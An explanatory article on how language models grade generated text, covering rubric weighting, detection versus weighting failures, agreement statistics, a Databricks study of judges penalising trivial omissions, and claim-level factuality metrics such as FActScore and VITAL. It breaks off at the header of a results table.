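# Language models as judges of generated text: why they misjudge which topics matter

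## How language models grade text, and what weighing topics means

In LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model (LLM) grades a piece of text, usually one that another model wrote. An LLM is a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to continue text and answer questions, and one that grades text is called a judge. Researchers use judges to compare models and to produce scores that new models learn from. To grade well, a judge has to identify what is right and wrong in a text and decide how much each point matters. Some judges identify these points correctly but weigh them badly, giving a good answer a low score for a trivial omission or barely lowering the score when a key fact is false.

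### From word overlap to judges

In natural language generation, a program produces ordinary prose, such as translations, summaries, stories and dialogue. The output is hard to grade because no single answer is correct and quality has several aspects, as Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*. A good news summary keeps the key information, stays true to the article and reads smoothly, and many different summaries of the same article can do all three.

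For two decades researchers mostly avoided the problem by counting words. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference answer, usually one written by a person. This is fast and cheap, and it gives the same result every time. But a good paraphrase can get a low score. "Investigators halted the trial early" shares only the word "the" with "researchers stopped the study ahead of schedule". A text can also score well when it contradicts the reference, since "the drug is not safe" matches "the drug is safe" almost perfectly.

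In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues considered such measures ineffective for open-ended requests, like one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as the grader instead. On first-turn questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human expert 85% of the time, while two human experts agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. In both cases GPT-4 agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other, which did much to make the method respectable.

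Researchers quickly adopted language models as judges. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had language models extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text. Judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025, so judges became more common than human evaluation in 2025. Word counting remained in use, and about 95% of papers still report automatic metrics of some kind. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge against human ratings.

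A three-point lead is small, though, and a check on 110 papers showed that the extraction tended to over-report both judges and human evaluation. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) used a keyword search of 24,291 papers and found human evaluation steady at 34–42% a year since 2018, with only 224 papers using judges in 2025. Its search patterns undercount by design, and it covers a broader collection of papers. Both studies find that the use of judges is rising, but they disagree on whether human evaluation is declining.

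### Three ways to ask for a grade

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one text on its own. The prompt can be as short as "Rate this answer from 1 to 10 for how well it answers the question." The method scales easily, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between two answers and that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes.

Pairwise comparison uses a prompt such as "Here are a question and two answers, A and B. Which is better? Reply A, B or tie." People often find choosing easier than scoring, and the same seems to be true of many models. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and a judge may prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which researchers call position bias.

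Grading against a reference answer adds a trusted answer to either format: "Here are a question, a correct solution and a student's answer. Does the student's answer match the solution?" This can make grading much more accurate. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions in two orders each, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6. When it first solved the problem without seeing the answers, then graded them with its own solution as the reference, it failed in 3. GPT-4 could do much of the maths, but seeing the wrong answers had misled it.

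### Where the weights come in

Any of these prompts can ask for one overall verdict, or it can break the job into criteria. A criterion is a single quality or requirement, such as correctness, and a rubric is a written list of them. The usual way to turn a rubric into a score, which *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, is a weighted sum:

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ = Σ wₖvₖ

Here vₖ is 1 if the text meets criterion k and 0 if it does not. The weight wₖ is how much that criterion counts. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Rubric judges typically use equal weights, which isn't neutral because it treats every criterion as equally important.

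Suppose someone asks when the last train to the airport leaves. The departure time is essential, while the platform, the fare and the length of the journey are useful extras. Answer A gives only the correct time, and Answer B gives all three extras but leaves out the time.

| Fact | Equal weight | Unequal weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure time | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
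| Platform | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Fare | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Journey length | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Score, equal weights | | | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Score, unequal weights | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the useless answer, B, wins by a wide margin. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking without changing either answer or the verdict on any fact. If the time carries weight w and the extras split the rest, A scores w and B scores 1 − w, so A wins when w is more than one half.

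In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this method explicit aggregation. The judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a fixed formula combines them. They used weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one, and divided the total by the sum of the weights. Visible weights can still be badly chosen. On the train question, with three optional extras, A beats B by 0.53 to 0.47. Add a fourth optional extra that B also supplies, and B wins by 0.55 to 0.45, although no existing label has changed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the general problem compensation, meaning that a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones.

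People can at least see explicit weights and dispute them. Under implicit aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria together, combines them itself and returns one overall score. Some faults still affect the score more than others, but these weights are unwritten and hidden. Even if a prompt labels one criterion "essential", the judge decides how much weight to give it. Implicit scores still gave the best results overall in the training experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, where fixed sums were easier to interpret but harder to tune.

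Researchers can estimate the hidden weights from behaviour. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of responses and had 21 judges choose a winner for each. Separately, the judges compared the responses on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. A regression then found the weights that best predict each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons. The weights were nearly the same when the team refitted them on different halves of the data, but they differed considerably between judges. The weights describe how a judge behaves and may not match anything the model computes internally.

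### Failing to notice and failing to weigh

A detection failure occurs when the judge does not detect an error or omission, which makes v wrong in the formula. A weighting failure occurs when the judge detects the fault but gives it too much or too little weight, which makes w wrong. However, most evaluations record only s.

In the train question with unequal weights, an answer that states the wrong time and gives two of the three extras deserves 0.2. If a judge returns 0.9, it may have taken the wrong time for the right one and added 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1. Or it may have caught both the wrong time and the missing extra but given them a weight of 0.05 each, leaving 0.9 for the rest. These mistakes produce the same score but need different remedies. A reference answer would help a judge that missed the wrong time, but would do little for one that had already noticed it.

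Both kinds of failure occur in real grading. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judges mark 224 high-school maths answers using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. One student wrote 2 sin 2x where the correct expression was sin 2x, which invalidated most of what followed. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 11. This was a weighting failure, because Gemini labelled the slip a "Major Error" in its explanation but still gave credit for the later steps. Another student wrote a fragment of a derivation and left the second half of the question blank. The expert gave 1 mark. Gemini gave 7, commenting that the student had correctly solved the first part, so it seems to have missed the gaps in the derivation.

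These cases are hand-picked, and a model's written explanation is imperfect evidence of how it reached its score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) offers some support from inside the models, concluding that a judge can hold information about a summary's quality that its score leaves out. So a score that doesn't reflect a fault does not prove that the judge failed to detect it.

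Cao and colleagues offer the broadest evidence that judges can agree on how two responses compare on each attribute but weigh the attributes differently. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, after the team excluded two judges with severe position bias. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. However, many of these pairs have no objectively better response, so a difference in weights is not necessarily an error. Agreement also fell to 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, where detection matters most.

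A language model judge can give the wrong weight to facts, to criteria, or to features that should not count at all. Facts are weighed as claims, which are single checkable statements from a text. A vital claim is one the user needs for an answer, such as a departure time, and salience is how important a piece of information is relative to the rest. A judge can also misjudge the importance of whole criteria. Cao and colleagues estimate that one of Google's Gemma models gives empathy more weight than correctness, which might suit a counselling service but would be alarming in a pharmacy. The features that should not count include an answer's place in the prompt and its length. Length bias is a preference for longer text regardless of quality. Rubrics do not list these features, so checking the rubric will not reveal them.

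### Checking a judge against people

The simplest check on a judge is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It misleads when nearly all the answers are good. If 95 of 100 answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the person 95% of the time but catches none of the bad answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the formula:

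κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders voted independently at their usual rates. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.95 and kappa is 0. *ContextAdapt* (2026) gives a less extreme example, in which two judges agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about correctness but had a kappa of only 0.453. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 83% agreement.

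Kappa can also mislead when the data are lopsided. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of them bad. Judge A misses 20 of the bad ones and Judge B misses 36, but B raises fewer false alarms, so B is right 90% of the time and A 85%. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is also higher for B, at about 0.42 against 0.38. The team prefers to average the share of bad responses caught and the share of good ones passed, which puts A ahead by 0.81 to 0.75. They want to compare how often different models misbehave, but someone who has to review every false alarm by hand might still choose B.

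Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ordering of texts or systems matches people's. Spearman's version runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one, and it doesn't change if the judge scores everything too high or too low by the same amount. In *CroissantMiner* (2026), the judge was more lenient than people in 45 of their 57 disagreements, yet its average scores for 18 systems had a rank correlation of 0.746 with theirs. The contrast was starker in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), which used trivia questions. A crude program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99, despite mediocre agreement on individual answers. Some judges with over 90% agreement gave models overall scores more than 10 points away from the human ones.

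These measures don't assess the weights directly. When good answers are good on every criterion and bad answers are bad on every criterion, almost any set of weights produces the right order, so even a judge with absurd weights will pass. Only answers that are strong on some criteria and weak on others, like the two about the train, test the weights. A judge can therefore agree with people on overall quality but agree poorly on individual criteria. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in published results, where judges matched people moderately well on overall quality but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was near or below 0.4.

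## A software documentation tool whose judge penalised trivial omissions

Suppose a developer asks a documentation tool how a feature works, and the tool explains it correctly but leaves out the release date, which the reference answer includes. A judge comparing the two texts might reject the answer, even though the developer never asked about the date. Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025), in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, use this example to argue that judges misjudge which topics matter. They wrote a new prompt to correct this and found that the judge's agreement with people rose by about 6 percentage points. Chance doesn't explain most of that rise, but their experiment can't show that better weighting caused it.

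### Why a judge might care about a release date

Xie and colleagues trace the problem to training data. Language models learn which details people usually include, and in their account a judge treats a missing one as a serious gap, regardless of what the user wanted to know.

Xie and colleagues offer little evidence for this. The three papers they cite in support, from 2019 to 2021, are about how well models recall facts and whether they repeat popular falsehoods, not about grading. The release date is a hypothetical example. The one real question printed in the paper, about the syntax of a function called schema_of_csv, doesn't illustrate the problem either, because the tool's answer matches the reference almost word for word. Xie and colleagues also don't count how often their original judge rejected a good answer over something trivial.

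A simpler explanation is that a judge comparing an answer with a reference may treat everything in the reference as required and anything else as suspect. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering on Korean statutes, found a similar pattern. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and nearly all the disagreements were acceptable answers that it rejected. In many of these cases, the reference was a short official answer, and the judge marked the response down for being more specific. But it also accepted generic answers that people marked down for leaving out an essential name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

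The complaint is credible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Mathew and colleagues in which language models grading essays penalised minor errors that people discounted. Whether conventional details in training data are the cause remains untested.

### Three kinds of fact

The correction sorts facts by importance. Critical facts directly address the user's question, and an answer without them is much weaker. Supporting facts add context but are not necessary for correctness. Trivial facts are optional, and the judge should not penalise an answer for omitting them. If someone asks how to switch on a feature, the command is critical, a note on the permissions it needs might be supporting, and the release date is trivial.

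The procedure has six steps:

1. Compare the facts in the tool's answer with those in the reference answer.
2. Identify the critical and supporting facts in the reference, and check whether the tool's answer contains them.
3. Allow the tool's answer to include relevant facts that the reference lacks.
4. Permit omissions of trivial facts without penalty.
5. Compute the evaluation measures and put them in a structured format.
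6. Return the result.

The judge returns seven fields: a semantic similarity between 0 and 1; a ratio of matching facts; separate counts of the critical, supporting and trivial facts missed; a final score between 0 and 1; and a written explanation. Xie and colleagues don't report the counts, which could have shown where the judge noticed an omission but weighed it badly, for example by listing one missing trivial fact and nothing else, then giving a score of 0.4.

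Despite the paper's title, the prompt contains no numerical weights, and no formula connects the counts to the final score. Two judges could each find a single supporting fact missing and give scores of 0.9 and 0.5 without either breaking an instruction. The aggregation is still implicit, though the prompt gives some advice about priorities.

The wording of the judge's prompt is also looser than the design. It doesn't define the three kinds of fact, and its instruction that the answer should not miss any critical or supporting facts treats both kinds alike, although supporting facts are supposed to be unnecessary for correctness.

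More surprisingly, the prompt leaves out the user's question. A critical fact is one that addresses the question, so the judge has to guess the question from the reference answer. This is often easy. The reference for schema_of_csv, for example, begins by restating what the user asked. But the importance of a fact can change with the question, even when the text stays the same. *Correctness judge*, a product guide from Databricks, the data and AI software company where two of the three authors work, includes the example question "When was MLflow released?" The release date is the one fact that the answer to this question must contain.

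### Agreement before and after

The test used 192 questions about Databricks documentation, each with a human-curated reference answer. In the tool, a search program retrieved relevant pages and Meta's Llama 3 70B then wrote the answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The questions averaged 21 words and the answers 139.

In the first step, a version of GPT-4o customised for this dataset judged the answers without the new prompt. In the second, five other judges graded them with it. The new prompt doesn't include the first judge's verdict, so these judges graded the answers afresh. Xie and colleagues measured the "human alignment rate", which is the percentage agreement with people. The counts below follow from their percentages.

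| Judge | Agreement | Answers out of 192 | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: customised GPT-4o, without the new prompt | 85.9% | 165 | |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 181 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 170 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1% | 171 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93.8% | 180 | 15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.8% | 184 | 19 |

The five new judges average 92.3%, which is 6.4 percentage points above the baseline's 85.9%, or about 12 more answers. The paper doesn't explain how people graded the answers or what final score counted as an acceptance. The cut-off matters because moving it from 0.5 to 0.9, say, could change the agreement rate without changing any scores.

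A paired test, which looks only at the answers where the old and new judges disagree, would show whether the gains could be luck. Xie and colleagues didn't run one, but the counts limit the possible results. GPT-4o-mini gained 5 answers. Even if it corrected 5 of the baseline's mistakes and made no new ones, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gains of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral pass that threshold even on the least favourable assumption, that the new judge shared none of the baseline's mistakes. Whether Llama 3.1 70B passes depends on how many mistakes it shared with the baseline. So for at least three of the new judges, the improvement in agreement with people is unlikely to be luck.

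The paper's significance tests compare the scores of the five new judges with each other and leave out the baseline. GPT-4o-mini's scores differed reliably from those of the other four, and no other pair differed reliably. The tests show whether some judges gave higher scores than others, but not how often the judges were right. Xie and colleagues describe judges that consistently gave high scores as strong performers, but such judges may just score too generously.

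### Model and prompt changed together

Every comparison with the baseline changes both the judge and the prompt. The baseline used a customised GPT-4o with the old prompt, while all five new judges used only the new prompt. Even the ordinary GPT-4o is a different judge from the customised one. Mixtral might have reached 95.8% with the old prompt, or the baseline might have improved just as much with the new one.

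Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, show how to separate the effect of the judge model from that of the prompt. They tested 60 combinations of ten newer models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort on the same 600 answers to very hard questions. They gave each judge the correct answers. Changing only the model moved accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 0.4 for changing only the prompt.

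That makes a 6.4-point gain look large for a change of model alone, but on the 47 answers the judges disagreed on most, changing the model moved accuracy by 12.7 points, and changing the prompt moved it by 2.1. The effect of a new model therefore depends on how many borderline answers a dataset contains, and nobody knows how many of the 192 were borderline. The correct labels in this experiment also came partly from the judges' consensus, which probably makes the judges look more accurate than they are.

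Mixtral may also not be an especially good judge. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used the same pair of prompts to have 54 models, including all five of the new judges, grade 1,994 answers against references. Of the five, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest correlation with people, at 0.868, followed by Llama 3.1 405B at 0.862, Mixtral at 0.823, GPT-4o at 0.818 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.804. Llama 3.1 70B had come fourth in the Databricks test. Correlation and agreement are different measures, and the questions were different, so the two rankings don't contradict each other. But Mixtral's win may depend heavily on the particular prompt, cut-off or dataset.

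The new prompt combines several changes. It tells the judge to forgive trivial omissions and also to allow additional facts. In the Korean legal study, extra detail was one of the main reasons the judge wrongly rejected answers. If the Databricks baseline also wrongly rejected answers for extra detail, allowing additional facts, rather than distinguishing three kinds of fact, could account for part of the gain.

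### A more lenient judge could produce the same gain

The new prompt mostly gives judges reasons to accept answers. When most answers are good, leniency raises a judge's percentage agreement even if the judge cannot distinguish important facts from trivial ones.

Xie and colleagues don't report how many answers people accepted. If people accepted 184 of the 192, a judge that approved everything would score 95.8%, the same as Mixtral, while missing all 8 answers people rejected. Such a judge would beat the baseline only if people accepted at least 166 answers, or 86.5%.

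Two error rates would settle the matter. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write q₁ for the share of good answers that a judge accepts, called its sensitivity, and q₀ for the share of bad answers that it rejects, called its specificity. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

agreement = θq₁ + (1 − θ)q₀

The figures below are invented for a set of 176 good answers and 16 bad ones. The baseline row has the same agreement as the real baseline, and the other two rows have the same agreement as GPT-4o.

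| Judge | Good answers accepted | Bad answers rejected | Agreement | Share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 150 of 176 | 15 of 16 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| New judge with better weights | 166 of 176 | 15 of 16 | 94.3% | 87.0% |
| New judge that is only more lenient | 176 of 176 | 5 of 16 | 94.3% | 97.4% |

The judge with better weights rejects fewer good answers than before and catches just as many bad ones. The lenient judge has an equally high agreement rate, but it accepts 11 of the 16 bad answers. It accepts 97.4% of all answers when only 91.7% are good, which makes the documentation tool look better than it is.

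Lee and colleagues correct for this with an older formula from medical screening. If p̂ is the share of answers the judge accepts, the estimated true share is

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the lenient judge, this is (0.974 + 0.3125 − 1) / 0.3125, or about 0.917, which is right. But someone first has to measure q₀ and q₁ on answers that people have graded. The formula also corrects only the tool's overall rating, so the 11 bad answers are still marked as good.

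Some judges are this lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% for a judge that approved everything. In *OSReward* (2026), where models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one.

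Asking a judge to be lenient doesn't always change its verdicts, however. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had their best small judges grade answers under six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one. Accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. Each question had a single checkable answer, which leaves less room for leniency than a long answer about documentation does.

More detailed instructions can make judges stricter. In the experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long one. The choice of model also mattered. On 124 answers that almost all the judges agreed about, three OpenAI models erred only by wrongly rejecting answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by wrongly accepting them. Swapping the judge, as Xie and colleagues did, can therefore change how lenient the grading is even if the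 prompt stays the same.

The score distributions don't show whether judges agreed with people because they were lenient or because they graded accurately. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave high scores and often agreed with people, while GPT-4o-mini gave more low scores and agreed least. If most answers were good, either lenient or accurate grading would produce this pattern. Mixtral fits it less neatly, since it agreed with people most often but gave lower and more varied scores than GPT-4o.

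### The same judges with and without help

There seems to be no direct replication, but another Databricks team ran a better-controlled test of a related idea. In *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes*, Liu, Zaharia and Datta used about 200 real requests to Databricks Assistant, a coding helper. Engineers wrote a short note for each request on what a good answer needs. For a question about deleting every table in a schema (a named group of tables), the note allows either of two methods but requires a warning about risks if the answer deletes the whole schema. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo then judged the same answers with and without the notes.

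Liu and colleagues also report how many answers people and judges accepted, which lets us calculate both kinds of error. Wrong acceptances plus wrong rejections equal the disagreement rate, and wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections equal the judge's acceptance rate minus the human one. People accepted 71.9% of the answers that Llama 3 70B wrote, while GPT-4 without notes accepted 96.9% and disagreed with people on 25.3%. The two error rates add up to 25.3 points and differ by 25.0, so almost all the errors were wrong acceptances. The last two columns below come from the same calculation and are approximate.

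| Judge of Llama 3 70B's answers | Answers accepted | Agreement with people | Good answers accepted | Bad answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.9% | 74.7% | almost 100% | 10% |
| GPT-4 with notes | 73.1% | 96.3% | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.1% | 76.3% | 91% | 38% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with notes | 65.6% | 91.3% | 90% | 96% |

Leniency can't explain these gains, because both judges became much better at catching bad answers and still accepted nearly as many good ones. But the judges started out too lenient, which is the opposite of the fault Xie and colleagues describe. The notes supply technical facts as well as priorities. Much of the improvement is probably in detecting bad answers, which a judge can't do without information about how Databricks works.

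Notes can also make a judge too strict. When GPT-4o wrote the answers, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly rejected about 5% of them without the notes and 13% with them. Its agreement with people still rose from 77.5% to 84.4%, because wrong acceptances fell by more than wrong rejections rose. Some of the engineers who wrote the notes also rated the answers, which may also have raised agreement.

These figures weaken the leniency objection somewhat. Llama 3 70B also wrote the 192 documentation answers. If people had accepted 71.9% of those, 138 would have been good and 54 bad. Mixtral would have had to reject at least 46 of the 54 bad answers to agree with people on 184, and an indiscriminately lenient judge could not have done that. However, questions that the documentation answers directly are probably easier than requests for help with code, so the true share of good answers may have been much higher.

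A decisive experiment would have every judge, including the customised GPT-4o, grade the same answers with both prompts and a cut-off fixed in advance. A third prompt could allow extra facts without mentioning the three kinds of fact, to isolate the effect of the categories. The experiment would need to report error rates separately for good and bad answers and include a reasonable number of bad ones, because with only 8, one changed verdict moves the catch rate by 12.5 percentage points.

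The most direct test would be to take answers that people had accepted and delete a trivial fact from one copy of each answer and a critical fact from another. A judge with sensible weights should accept only the copy missing the trivial fact. A lenient judge would accept both copies, and an overly strict one would reject both.

Separate error rates are practical to collect. In *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of documentation that changes between software versions, researchers checked 306 answers by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. They estimated that the judge was wrong about 2.5% of the answers it accepted and 5.5% of those it rejected, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A user can work out from these rates how far to trust each verdict, but not what share of all bad answers the judge catches. Databricks' *How quality is assessed with LLM judges* lists false positive and false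 negative rates, along with Cohen's kappa, among the measures the company uses to check its judges.

Databricks' product advice also offers a different way to stop judges penalising trivial omissions, which is to give the judge only the minimal facts that a correct answer needs and, if the reference comes from another source, delete everything else. For a question about how a feature works, the judge would never see the release date, so it wouldn't need an instruction to be lenient about answers that omit it. This depends on someone writing a reference for each question, which isn't always possible, and the judge still has to weigh the remaining facts.

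## False key facts hidden in long, mostly correct answers

Suppose someone asks how many planets are in the solar system, and a model names the planets in order, describes several of them accurately and gives the total as nine. A grader that checks each statement separately and averages the verdicts would give this answer a high score, although it is wrong about the only thing the person asked. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) use the planets question to introduce this fault in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, and they measured it by planting errors in the answers to 6,733 questions. The fault is the opposite of the one at Databricks, where trivial omissions supposedly counted for too much.

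### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed grading long texts by splitting them into claims, which they call "atomic facts". A person or a language model checks each claim against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The score is a simple average:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims in the text

This is a form of precision, the share of a text's statements that are correct. Checking such small pieces makes sense because a single sentence often mixes truth and error, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. When human reviewers checked biographies of 183 people this way, ChatGPT scored 58% and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42%. The best automated version for each model came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

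Min and colleagues state that they give every claim equal weight. Biographies in their data averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, so each claim was worth between 2% and 4% of the score. In the rubric formula, this means wₖ = 1/n, where n is the number of claims. A rubric fixes n in advance, but here n depends on how much the graded model writes.

FActScore also does not penalize omissions, because it checks only the claims an answer makes. Min and colleagues cite an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. They recommend reporting the score together with the number of claims and how often the model declined to answer.

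### Lists of facts that an answer needs

Recall measures omissions by counting how many of the facts that a good answer should contain appear in the answer being judged. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot test of this idea at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each of 25 questions, assessors listed relevant facts, called nuggets, and marked as vital those that a good answer must include.

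For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets. The three vital ones covered his work as an actor, his accident and his treatment. The rest, including his autobiography, were optional. Recall counted only vital nuggets, so one system's answer, which contained two of them, had a recall of 2/3. Since a system could get perfect recall by returning every document it had, Voorhees also penalised length. Each nugget found, vital or optional, earned an allowance of 100 characters.

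NIST adopted the method for the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, its series of contests for search systems, and used it again in 2004 (Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*). Researchers came to call the optional nuggets "okay".

Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, criticized the division of nuggets into vital and okay. An answer with every okay nugget but no vital one scored zero, which they thought unfair to users who would still find it helpful. They also found the labels somewhat arbitrary. For the eye care company Bausch & Lomb, the assessor marked "in 50 countries" as vital but not the location of its headquarters.

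Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median system scored zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. Some questions had only one vital nugget, so an answer that missed it scored zero. For a 2005 question asking for further information about the F16 fighter plane, the only vital nugget was that the first F16s were built in 1974.

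Their remedy came from the pyramid method for grading summaries, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* in 2004. Several people summarise the same documents, and each fact's weight is the number of summaries that include it. In one set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four reported that two Libyans had been accused, which gave that fact a weight of 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, 1991, for a weight of 3. The few facts that everyone includes form the top of the pyramid, and the many that only one person includes form its base. The score is

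P = total weight of the facts in the summary / highest total possible with that many facts

If the two heaviest facts weigh 4 and 3, a two-fact summary with weights of 3 and 1 scores 4/7, or 0.57. Nenkova and Passonneau needed at least five human summaries to get stable scores. With only one, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5, depending on which human summary they used.

Lin and Demner-Fushman applied the same idea to nuggets. They combined the official "vital" and "okay" labels with those of nine more assessors and weighted each nugget by how many people called it vital. The resulting system rankings had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.94 with individual assessors' rankings, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 for rankings based on the official labels alone. Most of this gain came from adding a second assessor.

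*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) used language models to do the assessors' work. GPT-4o extracted nuggets from relevant documents and labeled them vital or okay, and a language model then checked which ones each answer contained. Five of the nuggets for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade included four vital ones and one okay one. One system's answer fully covered two of these vital nuggets and only partly covered the okay one. If partial matches earn nothing, recall is 2/5 over all five nuggets and 2/4 over the vital ones. The automatic scores ranked whole systems much as NIST's assessors did, but agreed with them less reliably on individual questions.

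### How length dilutes an error

An answer with n claims, one of them false, gets a FActScore of 1 − 1/n. The score is 75% for 4 claims, 90% for 10, and about 95% for 22. A model could therefore raise its score from 75% to about 95% by adding 18 true background claims to a four-claim answer, without correcting the error. This would happen even if the grader had no preference for long answers.

In the planets example, the checker may well mark "nine planets" as false. The error would then be detected but weighted wrongly, and the fault would lie in the averaging formula rather than the language model. The formula gives this error the same weight as a trivial one. Wanner and colleagues compare it with an answer that correctly says "eight" but swaps Earth and Venus in the list. Both answers contain one false claim and get the same score.

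An obvious correction is to average over only the vital claims. If 4 of the 22 claims are vital and one of those is false, precision over the vital claims is 75%, so the error lowers the score by 25 points instead of about 5.

### Planting errors in 6,733 answers

Wanner and colleagues built the VITALERRORS dataset from six existing collections of questions. In the dataset, 3,000 questions have a single answer and come from trivia, Google searches and puzzles that require combining several facts. The other 3,733 are open-ended, such as requests for a biography or technical questions from Stack Exchange.

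GPT-4o first answered every question in a paragraph, the "normal" answer, and then made two altered copies of each. For the "missing" version, it was prompted to remove the most important information for answering the question. For the "wrong" version, it was prompted to change the key fact in one sentence and leave everything else alone. When the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the normal answer included a sentence identifying him as Apache. The missing version dropped that sentence, and the wrong version changed "Apache" to "Sioux".

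GPT-4o next split each answer into claims, ranked them by importance to the question and labelled each one vital, okay or less important. Its prompt included an instruction to ignore whether a claim was true. Otherwise, it might have ranked "nine planets" low because the number is wrong, and the error would have dropped out of the vital group. The single-answer replies averaged 22.4 claims, 4.3 of them vital.

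Wanner and colleagues then calculated four measures, which they call VITAL:

- Vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims in the answer
- Vital recall = vital nuggets found in the answer / all vital nuggets for the question
- Response-level precision = 1 if any vital claim is unsupported, and 0 otherwise
- Response-level recall = 1 if any vital nugget is missing, and 0 otherwise

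Despite their names, the response-level measures flag problems, so lower scores are better. Vital recall is essentially the recall that Voorhees defined in 2003, with GPT-4o replacing the human assessor. The larger change is to precision, where the vital label now applies to claims in the answer itself. For comparison, the team used FActScore and an ordinary nugget recall that counts vital and okay nuggets equally.

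### Results for questions with one answer

All figures are percentages. The last two rows show the share of answers flagged.

| Measure | Normal | Missing key fact | Wrong key fact |
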